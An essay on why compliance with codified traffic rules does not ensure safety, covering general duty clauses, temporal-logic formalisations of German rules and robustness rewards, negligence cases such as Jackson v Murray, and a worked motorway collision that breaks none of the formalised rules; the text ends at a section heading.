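# Collisions and hazards that traffic-rule compliance does not prevent

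## What traffic rules require and what they leave to judgment

Traffic rules are the laws that govern how people drive, ride and walk on public roads. Most countries collect them in a traffic code, which covers speed limits, priority at junctions, following distances and the meaning of signs and signals. Legislators wrote these codes for human drivers, but engineers now also translate parts of them into software for automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. An ADS can keep to a speed limit very reliably, but a vehicle can obey every codified rule and still hit someone.

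Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, the speed limit, down a street in a German town with parked cars along both kerbs. The lane ahead is clear until a child steps out from between two of the parked cars, 15 metres in front. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car travels nearly 14 metres before it begins to slow and reaches the child at about 48 km/h. From 30 km/h, the same driver would stop in a little over 13 metres and miss the child. Both speeds are within the limit.

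### Specific rules and general duty clauses

A traffic code contains two kinds of provision. A specific rule, such as stopping at a red light or staying within a speed limit of 50, is one whose breach anyone can check from facts such as speed, position or the state of a signal. A general duty clause requires drivers not to endanger others, or to choose a speed that suits the conditions, and leaves them to judge what that means in each situation. A driver doing 50 may therefore obey the speed limit but still break the law.

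The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty concluded in Vienna, contains both fixed rules and duties that depend on judgment. Its member states agree to keep their own traffic rules in line with it. Article 13 requires those states to set maximum speed limits for all roads. It also requires every driver to adjust speed to the terrain, road surface, weather, load and traffic, so as to be able to stop "within his range of forward vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction". Article 7 more broadly requires road users to avoid "any behaviour likely to endanger or obstruct traffic", and drivers to take extra care around pedestrians and cyclists, especially children, elderly people and disabled people.

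Section 1(2) of Germany's traffic code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), gives people in traffic a general duty to harm or endanger no one, and to obstruct or inconvenience others no more than the circumstances make unavoidable. Under section 3(1), drivers "may only travel at a speed that allows them to be in constant control", in the translation that Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) use in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. They must also be able to stop within the stretch of road they can see. Section 3(3) sets 50 km/h as the maximum in built-up areas "even in the most favourable circumstances", which are unlikely to include a street lined with parked cars.

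Legislators can replace a standard that calls for judgment with a measurable one. The StVO requires a "sufficient" gap when overtaking, which is a matter of judgment, but sets the gap at 1.5 metres in town and 2 metres outside it when a motor vehicle overtakes a pedestrian or cyclist.

California's basic speed law, in Justia's *Vehicle Code Section 22350* (2024), forbids any speed "greater than is reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road, and any speed that endangers people or property. Under the next section, in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 22351*, a speed within the limit is lawful unless someone clearly proves that it broke the basic speed law. A speed above a prima facie limit, which creates a presumption rather than an absolute bar, is unlawful unless the driver proves that it did not break that law. Exceeding a prima facie limit therefore shifts the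 burden of proof to the driver, but the legal test is still the basic speed law.

European authorities interpret speed limits similarly. Austria's Supreme Court (OGH, 1974) held that a speed-limit sign forbids going faster but does not release drivers from the duty to go slower when conditions call for it. BGN, a German statutory accident insurer, reminds drivers that they don't have to drive at the limit, which is the highest speed the law allows in optimal weather, visibility and traffic.

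The driver doing 50 past the parked cars arguably broke section 3(1), or section 3(2a), which requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake so as to rule out any danger to children. If so, the case does not show that a driver can follow the rules and still be unsafe. But establishing the breach requires judging how dangerous the speed was on that street at that moment. Even the duty to be able to stop within the visible road requires more than arithmetic. The lane ahead was clear and the child came from the side, so someone must judge whether a child behind a parked car counts as a "foreseeable obstruction". Software would already need an estimate of danger to apply the general clauses.

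A rule-compliant trajectory is therefore a path and speed over time that breaks none of the specific rules in a stated rule set. This definition does not include the general clauses.

### From legal text to formula

Before a computer can check a trajectory against a rule, someone has to turn the legal text into mathematics. Esterle and colleagues developed a method with four main steps for doing this with the rules for German dual carriageways.

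1. Extract the rule. Split the text into a premise (when the rule applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do). A rule with no premise begins with "always". Exceptions go into the premise in negated form: keep right, if traffic is not dense.
2. Make the vague words concrete. German law permits overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. Courts had put the figure at 10 km/h for trucks, and for want of another value Esterle and colleagues used it for cars too.
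3. Define predicates. These are statements about measured quantities that are true or false at each instant, such as "the speed is below the limit".
4. Write the formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a time interval.

For a speed limit the result is very short. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, write it as

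$$G_{[0,T]}\,(v(t) < v_{\max})$$

where v(t) is the vehicle's speed at time t, v_max is the limit, and G stands for "globally": the predicate must hold at every moment from the start of the drive to its end at T. (Taken literally, the strict inequality makes exactly 50 in a 50 zone a breach, which German law does not. Formalisation involves a good many small choices of this sort.) Other operators express "eventually" and "until". Metric temporal logic adds time intervals in seconds, and signal temporal logic also handles measured values such as speeds and distances. Rules about following distance or overtaking need longer formulas with several predicates.

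The survey by Mehdipour and colleagues also contains a formula that requires a car to slow down whenever a pedestrian is on the road, until she reaches the pavement. On the street with the parked cars, this formula constrains the car only once the child is on the road, and by then a car doing 50 cannot stop in time.

General duty clauses are harder to formalise. Esterle and colleagues included the duty of constant control from section 3(1), but only as a limit on tyre forces, so a car complies if it never brakes, accelerates or turns harder than friction allows. They left out limited visibility and every rule that involves pedestrians or cyclists. This scope is reasonable for a dual carriageway, but it excludes every part of section 3 that bears on the child. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) argue more generally in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* that laws for drivers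 use vague terms to cover unforeseen circumstances, and that following only the rules that are easiest to formalise does not ensure compliance with those laws.

Mehdipour and colleagues explain that a "safety specification" in this literature is any formula of the form "this undesired thing never happens". "Stay in lane for all times" is one example, even though changing lanes is often the right thing to do. A proof that a vehicle meets its safety specification may therefore show nothing about whether the vehicle avoids collisions.

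### Robustness and reward

A formula in signal temporal logic can yield a number, called its robustness, as well as a verdict of true or false. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines robustness so that a positive value means the trajectory satisfies the formula, and the size of the number reflects how strongly the trajectory satisfies or violates it. For the speed limit, robustness is the smallest value of the limit minus the car's speed over the whole drive. In a 50 zone, a car that peaks at 47 scores +3, while one that reaches 56 for half a second scores −6, even if it stays under the limit for the rest of the drive. When a formula joins several conditions with "and", its robustness is the lowest of their scores.

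Engineers can also use such a score to train a driver. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total numerical reward over time. Engineers can subtract a fixed penalty for each violation, which works for simple rules such as speed limits, according to *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025). Or they can use the robustness value as the reward, so that a small breach lowers it less than a large one and a wide margin raises it more than a narrow one. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) did this early on in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*. In their simulated trials, the system learned faster than with hand-made rewards, and they then taught a robot to place toast. Huang and colleagues used robustness rewards for three German motorway rules, and had to add a separate reward for progress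 along the route.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, describe two drawbacks of using robustness as a reward. Robustness depends on the whole history of the drive, whereas standard learning methods assume that the current state contains all the relevant information. A system that maximises average robustness may also score very high on a few drives while frequently violating the formula on others. Bozkurt and colleagues instead train systems to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

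Few driving researchers reward compliance alone. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists safety, reaching the goal, comfort and rule compliance as distinct priorities, each with its own reward terms. How much a breach should cost relative to a crash is a matter of choice, and the choices differ a good deal:

- In *CaRL* (2025), running a red light and hitting something carry the same penalty of 1.0, and either one ends the drive.
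- Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, charge a flat amount for a red light but make the collision penalty grow with speed, so that a crash at 10 metres per second costs twice the base amount.
- *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets the penalty at 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

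### Risk

Once the penalty depends on how hard the car hits, or whom, the reward has begun to measure something other than compliance. Risk is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over outcomes:

$$R = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

A compliance score compares conduct with a list of rules, while a risk score estimates expected harm, whether or not any of those rules applies. Suppose a car drives at a steady 48 km/h where the limit is 50. Its robustness, the margin by which it keeps to the limit, is +2 on every such street. The chance that someone steps out inside the car's stopping distance might be one in ten million on an empty road with open verges and one in ten thousand outside a school at closing time. With these invented figures and equally severe injuries, the risk would be a thousand times higher outside the school, but the robustness would still be +2.

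Breaking a rule can also lower the risk. Huang and colleagues mention a driver who briefly exceeds the speed limit to avoid an obstacle.

A collision penalty brings some of this judgment into training indirectly. Since a reinforcement-learning system maximises expected reward, a penalty that rises with severity acts as a crude measure of risk, provided that training includes enough collisions of the relevant kinds. A penalty for rule violations does this only where the rules happen to correspond to the danger.

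### Three gaps between compliance and safety

A vehicle that follows the rules can still collide with someone who breaks them. Article 20 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* forbids pedestrians to step onto the carriageway away from a crossing unless they have first made sure that they will not impede vehicles. The child in the example broke this rule. The collision would not happen if everyone followed the rules, but small children cannot be relied on to do so.

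Rules also permit a range of conduct, some of which can be dangerous. A speed limit of 50 allows driving at 50, 30 or 10, so a driver who hits a child and one who stops in time may both have complied with that specific rule. A stricter limit would narrow the range, but it would also slow every car on the street when no child is nearby.

Some hazards appear in no rule. If a ladder is working loose on the roof of the van in front, the following driver's speed, distance and lane position may all comply with the rules, and no rule about ladders requires that driver to drop back or change lanes. This problem differs from a limit set too high, where a rule covers the right quantity but too loosely. Tightening the existing rules would not necessarily help with the ladder, because none of them covers the quantity that matters.

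A single collision can involve more than one of these gaps. In the collision involving the child, she broke a rule, and the driver chose the dangerous end of the range the law allowed.

### The case for rules

None of this makes rules a poor substitute for risk estimates. They do two things that risk estimates do badly.

Traffic rules make road users predictable to one another. A driver with a green light can cross a junction at speed only because she expects the cross traffic to stop. If all drivers acted on private estimates of danger, each would have to guess what the others would do, and a car that stopped abruptly to lower its own risk might raise the risk for the car behind. The Convention forbids abrupt braking unless safety requires it. The StVO protects expectations even where it tells drivers to set a rule aside. A driver with priority must give it up if the situation demands, but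 others may rely on that only once they have reached an understanding with the yielding driver. Predictability is imperfect because provisions within a code can conflict. Esterle and colleagues point out that German law gives priority to traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway and also requires drivers to merge alternately where a lane ends, without stating which provision prevails.

Specific rules are also easy to check. To see whether a car obeyed the speed limits, an evaluator needs only a record of its speed and a map of the limits. A risk estimate depends on assumptions about how often children step into the road, how fast the car would be going when it hit one, and how to weigh one injury against another, and competent engineers can disagree about each of these. A manufacturer that grades its own vehicles therefore has much more room to choose flattering assumptions when it measures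 risk than when it measures compliance with speed limits.

That advantage does not extend to the general duty clauses. People usually judge compliance with those clauses after the event. In a negligence case such as *Jackson v Murray*, judges who know how the collision happened decide what a careful driver would have done.

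## A driver within the speed limit found negligent: Jackson v Murray

Lesley Jackson was 13 when a car hit her on the A98 in north-east Scotland on 12 January 2004. The UK Supreme Court set out the facts in *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015), the last of three judgments in her case. At about 4.30 pm, a school minibus stopped opposite the track to her parents' farm. The sun had set 40 minutes earlier, the road had no street lighting, and the speed limit was 60 mph. The minibus had its headlights and hazard lights on and carried school-bus signs front and rear. The cars behind it had stopped.

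The driver, Murray, was coming the other way at about 50 mph. He could see the minibus from at least 200 metres away and had seen it on that road before, but he did not slow down. Jackson walked between the back of the minibus and the car behind it, paused, took a step or two into the road and began to run when Murray's car was only 30 to 40 metres away. He did not know she was there until his car hit her, still at about 50 mph. She survived with severe injuries. In his evidence, Murray treated the risk of children running out as irrelevant to his driving because it was "not his fault".

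### Negligent at 50 in a 60 limit

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the other party failed to take reasonable care not to injure others (a breach of the legal duty of care) and that this failure caused the injury. The duty applies whether or not anyone broke a specific rule, and the judges identified none that Murray had broken.

Lord Tyre, the trial judge, found the driver negligent because he did nothing in response to the minibus. A careful driver would have recognised that children were likely to get off it, and foreseen that one of them might, "however foolishly", try to cross. That driver would have slowed to between 30 and 40 mph, kept to no more than 40 for at least the last 100 metres, and watched for anyone stepping out.

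Causation was less obvious because, once Jackson had appeared from behind the minibus, Murray could not have reacted in time to avoid her, even if he had been looking. Lord Tyre therefore asked where she would have been if the car had arrived later. A car takes 4.47 seconds to cover 100 metres at 50 mph and 5.59 seconds at 40 mph. He held that the extra 1.12 seconds would have been enough for her to escape. A running child covers about four metres in that time, roughly the width of the lane.

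(Any delay would have had this effect, including a late start from home. But Murray owed nobody a late start, whereas he did owe it to the people getting off the bus to slow down as he approached them.)

A driver who kept to the reasonable speed and did everything else Lord Tyre expected could still have killed a child who ran out a second later than Jackson did. Lord Reed, who gave the Supreme Court's main judgment, quoted the Highway Code's warning that a car at 40 mph will probably kill any pedestrian it hits.

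### From 90 per cent to 50

Jackson had been careless too, and British law reduces an injured person's damages to reflect their share of the responsibility. The two sides appear to have agreed the full value of her claim at £2.25 million, according to the UKSC Blog's *Case Preview*, so each percentage point would have been worth £22,500.

| Court | Jackson's share | Damages left to her |
|---|---|---|
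| Trial judge (Lord Tyre) | 90% | £225,000 |
| Scottish appeal court (Extra Division of the Inner House) | 70% | £675,000 |
| UK Supreme Court, by 3 to 2 | 50% | £1,125,000 |

Lord Tyre thought Jackson had committed "an act of reckless folly". The appeal judges disagreed with the word "reckless". They pointed out that a 13-year-old has less judgment and self-control than an adult, and that even adults find it hard to judge the speed of approaching headlights in poor light. They also gave more weight to Murray's speed, but still held Jackson mainly responsible.

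Lord Reed could not see how the appeal judges had put Jackson's share of the responsibility at 70%. They had accepted that Murray's conduct contributed more to the collision than hers, so the figure made sense only if she was far more to blame than he was, and their reasons did not support that. In his view, the injury depended on the conduct of both, because the car would have passed if she had waited, and Murray would have missed her if he had slowed down and kept a proper lookout.

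Lord Hodge, with Lord Wilson, dissented. He might have put two-thirds of the responsibility on Jackson, but he considered 70% within the range on which judges can reasonably disagree. He described Murray as "well within the statutory speed limit" and at fault for failing to anticipate a foreseeable risk, while Jackson had either not looked or had seen the car and run anyway. Lord Reed called the same speed, 50 mph, "excessive". Murray's compliance with the limit may have influenced how much the dissenting judges blamed him, but neither side in the Supreme Court disputed that he had been negligent.

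### Compliance as evidence of care

American courts apply a similar principle to driving and much else. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of US case law, allows a court to find negligence despite compliance with a statute "where a reasonable man would take additional precautions". *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) traces this rule to *Grand Trunk Railway v Ives* (1892), a railway-crossing case in which the US Supreme Court held that legislators cannot fix in advance what care a railway must take "in every particular case". Compliance is some evidence of care, and a court may accept it as enough where nothing about the situation is unusual. Driving at 50 mph on an empty stretch of the A98, for example, would presumably have been careful.

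North Carolina judges, following the UNC School of Government's *Speed Restrictions* (1988), tell jurors that a driver below the posted limit must still slow down when a careful person would. The Massachusetts instructions, *Motor Vehicle Claims*, state that jurors can find a driver negligent without finding that he broke any law.

Breaking a traffic rule affects a finding of negligence much more than complying with one does. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute is designed to prevent the type of accident they caused and to protect the class of people that includes the victim. One listed excuse is that obeying the statute would have been more dangerous than breaking it.

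Critics have objected that this is lopsided, since breach can prove negligence but compliance cannot disprove it. Geistfeld's reply is that a statute usually addresses only some of the risks that the duty of care covers. Let B be the burden of a precaution, and PL the foreseeable risk that it would remove. If legislators considered only one risk, PL₁, and the duty also covers another, PL₂, then reasonable care requires any precaution for which

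$$B < PL_1 + PL_2$$

Someone who fails to take a precaution that was worth taking for PL₁ alone has clearly been careless, but someone who takes it may still have neglected PL₂. In Jackson v Murray, PL₁ would be the ordinary dangers of a fast rural road, and PL₂ the danger that a child would run out from behind the minibus, which nobody setting a national speed limit could have considered.

British judges do not calculate negligence in this way, but a rough estimate shows how little the precaution would have cost Murray. Suppose that slowing for the minibus and speeding up again delays a driver by five seconds, and that a driver's time is worth half a penny a second, or £18 an hour. The burden is then two and a half pence. With the injury valued at £2.25 million, slowing would be worthwhile if it prevented at least one such collision in every 90 million passes.

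Manufacturers, who would include the makers of automated cars, face much the same rule. According to Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance*, the traditional American position is that compliance with safety standards is relevant to whether a design is defective but does not settle the question. In late 2023 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court went further and barred evidence of compliance from product liability cases.

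### Other people's folly

Murray's view that a running child was not his fault had little chance in a British court after *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* (1949). A bus had hit Annie Upson on a light-controlled crossing in Baker Street while the lights were in the bus's favour. A taxi standing at the edge of the crossing had hidden her and the bus driver from each other. Commercial Motor's *Passing Comments* (1947) reported that the Court of Appeal found for her, but that its senior judge, the Master of the Rolls, dissented. He thought drivers could assume that other people would take reasonable care. In the House of Lords, then the highest court, Lord Uthwatt rejected this assumption because many people plainly do not take care. He said drivers need not anticipate every kind of folly, but they may not ignore the kinds that experience shows to be common.

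However, the bus driver in *Upson* had broken at least one specific rule. According to Commercial Motor's *L.T.E. Loses Lords Appeal on Crossings*, a regulation required drivers to approach any crossing slowly enough to stop, unless they could see that nobody was on it.

*FLR v Chandran* (2023) is closer to Jackson's case. Farmer (2023) reported that a hospital doctor was driving to work at 28 mph in a 30 mph zone when she hit a 12-year-old girl who had stepped onto a crossing while the light was green for traffic. According to the law firm Fieldings Porter, the judge considered 20 mph a reasonable speed because the morning was dark and wet and children were at a nearby bus stop. He held the driver 60% responsible.

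German courts start from the opposite presumption. Under the principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*), a driver may normally expect other people to obey the traffic rules unless there are signs that they will not. According to Omnilex (2023), the reasoning in a case that reached the Federal Court of Justice in 2023 was that a driver need not expect a pedestrian to keep walking past the middle of a multi-lane road when a car is already close.

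The principle has an exception for children, elderly people and people who need help, whom section 3(2a) of the StVO protects. The Federal Court of Justice applied the exception strictly in a 1993 judgment summarised in DGUV's *Regreß*. The court held that where a sign warns of children, drivers must expect a child to step out suddenly, in principle at any hour.

The exception weakens as children get older. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, also reports a case in which the reasoning was that a driver may expect a child of eleven and a half to take care when crossing a country road. Jackson was older, so her age alone might not have obliged a German driver to slow down, but the minibus would have. Under section 20(4) of the StVO, drivers, including oncoming drivers on the same carriageway, may pass a marked school bus only at walking pace when it is standing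 at a stop with its hazard lights on. At a German bus stop, Murray would have exceeded that limit by more than 40 mph.

The German and British approaches are closer in practice than in principle. A German driver can no longer rely on others to follow the rules once there are signs of danger, and a British driver is not liable every time someone else acts foolishly. Mr Justice Humphreys, who had found for Upson at her trial, later rejected the claim of a girl who got halfway over a crossing against the lights, turned back and ran into a bus. Commercial Motor reported him as saying that London traffic would have to stop if drivers had to wait for everyone to reach the pavement.

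### The hindsight objection

Critics have long complained that drivers cannot predict which foolish acts a court will expect them to foresee. Commercial Motor's *Safety Run Wild* (1959) protested that a High Court ruling against London's bus operator placed "an intolerable burden" on drivers and would, if followed, bring main-road traffic to a halt. The essay in UEFAP's *The Law of Negligence* argues more generally that the reasonable man is a "phantom" standing in for the court's own social judgment.

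The designers of an automated car have to decide how it will behave before any collision happens, and they cannot program it to be "reasonable" if a judge decides what that means only afterwards. They still have to work out what reasonable driving is, because Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to the standard of careful and competent human drivers.

The usual reply is that courts ask what a driver could have foreseen at the time. In the High Court's *Rainford v Lawrenson* (2014), another case about a girl hit near a school bus stop, Mrs Justice Patterson quoted an earlier appeal judgment that taking no precaution is negligent if the danger is "reasonably apparent", but not if it is "only a mere possibility" that a reasonable person would never think of. She also reminded herself not to apply the standard of an ideal driver or be influenced by hindsight.

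*Jackson v Murray* passes this test fairly well. Murray could see the stationary minibus from 200 metres away, and Lord Tyre's finding that he should have slowed down did not depend on knowing that anyone would run out. The three courts disagreed widely about percentages, but all three would have given a designer the same answer about whether to slow for a stopped school bus.

Like the driver in *FLR v Chandran*, the driver in *Gadsby v Hayes* had a green light, and there were children near the crossing. But she said she had slowed to about 15 mph, according to the National Archives' *Jessica Rose Gadsby v Julie Hayes (formerly Emms)*, and the court found no negligence. In *Atkinson v Kennedy*, a driver who had exceeded the speed limit was not liable because the collision was unavoidable, according to the summary alongside Road Traffic Accident Law's *Ellis v Kelly*.

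The reply does not fully answer the objection. A judge who resolves to ignore the outcome still knows what it was. Courts also see a very skewed sample of driving, because nobody sues the many drivers who pass a stopped bus at 50 mph when no child runs out. And the phrase "reasonably apparent" does not specify a probability.

The minibus calculation does not supply one. If slowing is worthwhile to prevent one severe injury in 90 million passes, a driver should probably slow for almost every parked van, which is close to what the critic of 1959 feared. Courts avoid this result by disregarding dangers that would not occur to a reasonable person, but they do not say how unlikely a danger must be before a driver may ignore it. A designer can program a car to estimate the chance that a child is behind a bus, but somebody still has to choose the chance at which the car slows.

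### What Lord Tyre needed to know

Murray was driving at 50 mph where the limit was 60, and those two numbers are enough to show that he complied with it. Lord Tyre also relied on facts about buses, children and sightlines to find him negligent. A bus that stops on a country road in the late afternoon is likely to be letting children off. Some of them will cross behind it without looking properly, and an oncoming driver cannot see them until they emerge. At 50 mph, he then has no time to react.

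Legislators can write some of this knowledge into a specific rule, as the German provision on school buses shows, but the rule then applies only when the features its drafters chose are present. If the bus driver forgets to switch on the hazard lights, the walking-pace rule does not apply, even though the children are just as likely to run out. The duty of care depends less on such features. Lord Tyre did not insist that Murray should have identified the minibus as a school bus, because it was enough that children were likely to get off it.

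The standard therefore depends on how likely a person is to appear, given everything the driver can see and already knows, as well as how badly the car would hurt that person and how easily the driver could slow down. A speed limit does not include any of these factors. This also matters for automated cars, such as the one that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 while travelling below the limit.

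## German motorway rules in temporal logic, and a collision that breaks none of them

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich translated a set of German motorway rules into formulas that software can check. Researchers there and elsewhere have since built on their rules. The rule set is a good test of what formal compliance guarantees, because lawyers advised on it and its main rule is based on a proof that a car which keeps its distance can stop in time.

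The group drew on the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions, a legal commentary and the lawyers' advice. In their view, traffic rules are vague because courts must be able to decide cases on incomplete evidence. An automated car records the traffic around it, so a checker can apply more exact rules. The group wrote each rule first in plain language, which lawyers could review, and then as a formula in metric temporal logic.

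| Rule | What the automated car must do |
|---|---|
| R_G1 Safe distance | Stay far enough behind any vehicle in its lane to avoid hitting it if it stops suddenly |
| R_G2 Braking | Not brake abruptly without reason |
| R_G3 Speed | Obey the limits for the lane and the vehicle type, be able to stop within its field of view, and be able to slow for a new limit without braking abruptly |
| R_G4 Traffic flow | Not drive so slowly that it impedes others |
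| R_I1 Stopping | Not stop, except in congestion or behind a standing vehicle |
| R_I2 Passing on the right | Not drive faster than traffic to its left, with exceptions for queues, broad lane markings and access ramps |
| R_I3 Turning | Not reverse or make a U-turn |
| R_I4 Emergency lane | Move aside in congestion to leave a lane for emergency vehicles |
| R_I5 Merging traffic | Not move into the rightmost lane when a vehicle ahead is about to join it from a ramp |

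These nine are a selection from a longer list that the group keeps online. None of the nine forbids a collision as such.

### The safe-distance rule

R_G1 comes closest to doing so. In full, it is

$$G\big(\text{in\_same\_lane}(x_{ego},x_o)\wedge\text{in\_front\_of}(x_{ego},x_o)\wedge\neg O_{[0,t_c]}(\text{cut\_in}(x_o,x_{ego})\wedge P(\neg\text{cut\_in}(x_o,x_{ego})))\Rightarrow\text{keeps\_safe\_distance\_prec}(x_{ego},x_o)\big)$$

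- x_ego and x_o are the states of the automated car and of one other vehicle: position, speed, acceleration, orientation and so on. The checker applies the formula to every vehicle within sensor range.
- G means "at every moment". The signs ∧, ¬ and ⇒ mean "and", "not" and "if … then".
- in_same_lane is true if the two vehicles share at least one lane. A car that straddles a line is in both lanes.
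- in_front_of is true if the other vehicle's rear bumper is further along the road than the automated car's front bumper.
- cut_in is true while the other vehicle occupies more than one lane, overlaps the automated car's lane and points towards it.
- P means "at the previous moment". The combination "cut_in now, but not at the previous moment" therefore picks out the instant at which a cut-in begins.
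- O, for "once", means that something was true at some moment in the past t_c seconds. The group set t_c to 3.
- keeps_safe_distance_prec is true if the gap to the vehicle ahead is larger than the safe distance.

In words: whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and it did not begin to cut in within the last three seconds, the automated car must keep the safe distance. That distance is

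$$d_{safe}=\frac{v_{ego}^2}{2|a_{ego}|}-\frac{v_o^2}{2|a_o|}+v_{ego}\,t_d$$

The first term is the automated car's braking distance, the second is that of the vehicle ahead, and the third is how far the automated car travels before it reacts. The group assumed full braking of 10 m/s² for the automated car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, with a reaction time t_d of 0.3 seconds. Two cars that both travel at 30 m/s then need a gap of only 11 metres, because the one behind reacts quickly and brakes almost as hard as the one ahead.

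The formula builds on *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016), which starts from the Vienna Convention's requirement that a driver be able to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes hard. Rizaldi and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to work out how large the gap must be. There is no collision if the car behind would stop short of the front vehicle's present position, and there must be one if it would stop beyond the point where the front vehicle stops. If it would stop between those two points, a collision is still possible, because a fast car with strong brakes can hit the vehicle ahead while both are moving. Maierhofer and colleagues ruled out such collisions by assuming that the vehicle in front can always brake harder, so comparing the two vehicles' stopping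 points is enough.

A car that satisfies the safe-distance condition is guaranteed not to run into the vehicle ahead, provided the braking figures are right. The guarantee holds only while R_G1 requires the condition.

### Why the rule has an exception

Suppose an automated car is following a lorry at a generous distance when another driver pulls into the gap. The automated car is immediately closer to the new vehicle than the safe distance, through no action of its own. Without the exception, it would be breaking the safe-distance rule.

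This happens in Esterle and colleagues' rule set, where the safe-distance rule applies at all times, with no exception for cut-ins. The StVO is less strict, requiring a sufficient distance only "as a rule". In their plain-language version, Maierhofer and colleagues give the automated car three seconds from the start of the cut-in to recover the distance.

*Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Manas and Paschke, 2023) distinguishes an exception, where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation, where someone breaks the rule. It notes that most earlier formalisations ignored exceptions. R_G1 includes one, which makes it one of the more careful attempts, but its exception removes the duty to keep a distance without replacing it with another duty.

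### A collision within the three seconds

The following example uses the group's parameters, but the scenario and the arithmetic are not theirs. An automated car is in the left lane of a motorway with no speed limit, passing slower traffic at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A car in the right lane, travelling at 22 m/s (79 km/h), pulls out 10 metres ahead of it. The safe distance is

$$\frac{30^2}{20}-\frac{22^2}{21}+30\times0.3\approx 45-23+9=31\text{ metres}$$

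The gap is less than a third of that, but the exception suspends R_G1 for three seconds after the other car crosses the line.

If nobody brakes, the automated car closes the gap at 8 m/s and hits the other car after 1.25 seconds, with 1.75 seconds of the exception left. By then the other car, moving sideways at 1 m/s, overlaps the automated car's path by about 30 centimetres, assuming the automated car is 1.9 metres wide and in the middle of a lane 3.75 metres wide.

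The automated car could easily have prevented this. After a delay of 0.3 seconds the gap is 7.6 metres, and the braking needed to shed 8 m/s within it is

$$\frac{8^2}{2\times7.6}\approx4.2\text{ m/s}^2$$

This is firm braking, but less than half of what the group assumes the car can do.

Contact does not trigger R_G1 either. The predicate in_front_of requires the other vehicle's rear bumper to be ahead of the automated car's front bumper, so it turns false when the bumpers meet. The "if" part of the rule is then false, and an if-then statement with a false "if" part counts as satisfied. Even without the exception, the unsafe gap before the crash would violate R_G1, but the crash itself would not.

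In the formula, the three-second deadline for the car to recover its distance matters only if the other vehicle is still in front when the deadline arrives, so a collision at 1.25 seconds removes the duty. The plain-language version seems to require braking, because it says that the car must recover its distance within three seconds, and a car that carries on at 30 m/s cannot do that. If the impact pushes the other car clear and the checker keeps running, it may record an unsafe gap at the three-second mark, after the crash. If the recording ends at the collision, it contains no breach.

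### The other eight rules

Most of the remaining rules are irrelevant to the example. The automated car does not stop, reverse or turn round, and it has no traffic on its left to overtake. There is no congestion or access ramp. The car complies with R_G3 because its speed is well below 50 m/s, the maximum in the group's figures for a field of view of 200 metres.

R_G2 matters more, because it might have discouraged the car from braking. The group treats deceleration of more than 2 m/s² as abrupt, and the car needed 4.2. But the rule's plain-language version permits abrupt braking when the safe distance to a vehicle in the same lane is too short, as it was here. The car was therefore free to brake, and equally free not to. (The printed formula for R_G2 has a slip. It comes out as "unnecessary braking" for any car that is not braking at all, which cannot be what the group intended.)

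R_G4, the traffic-flow rule, prohibits driving slowly enough to impede traffic. Where there is no speed limit, the group assumes a suggested speed of 36.66 m/s and treats a car as impeding traffic if it is at least 15 m/s slower, at or below 21.66 m/s. The rule excuses a slow car only if a vehicle ahead in its lane is slow by the same measure. The car that cut in was travelling at 22 m/s, slightly too fast to count as slow, so its presence would not excuse a car behind it for slowing to 21.66 m/s or below.

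The automated car complies with R_G4 when it drives into the other car at 30 m/s. To avoid the collision and restore its full safe distance by the three-second deadline, it must drop below 21.66 m/s for a while. If it stays above that speed, its gap at the deadline is about 5 metres instead of the nearly 7 it needs, even if it brakes at 10 m/s² after the 0.3-second delay. So if it stays in its lane and the other car holds its speed, it can avoid the crash only by breaking R_G1 or R_G4, although the crash itself breaks neither rule.

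The conflict has limited significance, since a speed limit of 120 km/h would lower the threshold to 18.3 m/s and remove it. It arises because the formula includes only one good reason for driving slowly, a slow vehicle ahead. The StVO forbids slow driving only "without good reason", and avoiding a collision is surely a good reason.

Manas and Paschke had a similar problem with an exception meant to let a car cross the stop line at a red light to make way for an emergency vehicle. Their formula requires a car at a red light either to stand behind the line or to cross it with a priority vehicle behind the car. To test the formula, they created a scenario in which the car stays put and the emergency vehicle hits it, and they classed this as a violation. But a car standing behind the line satisfies the first alternative, so the collision does not violate the formula as printed.

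### What happened to the general duty

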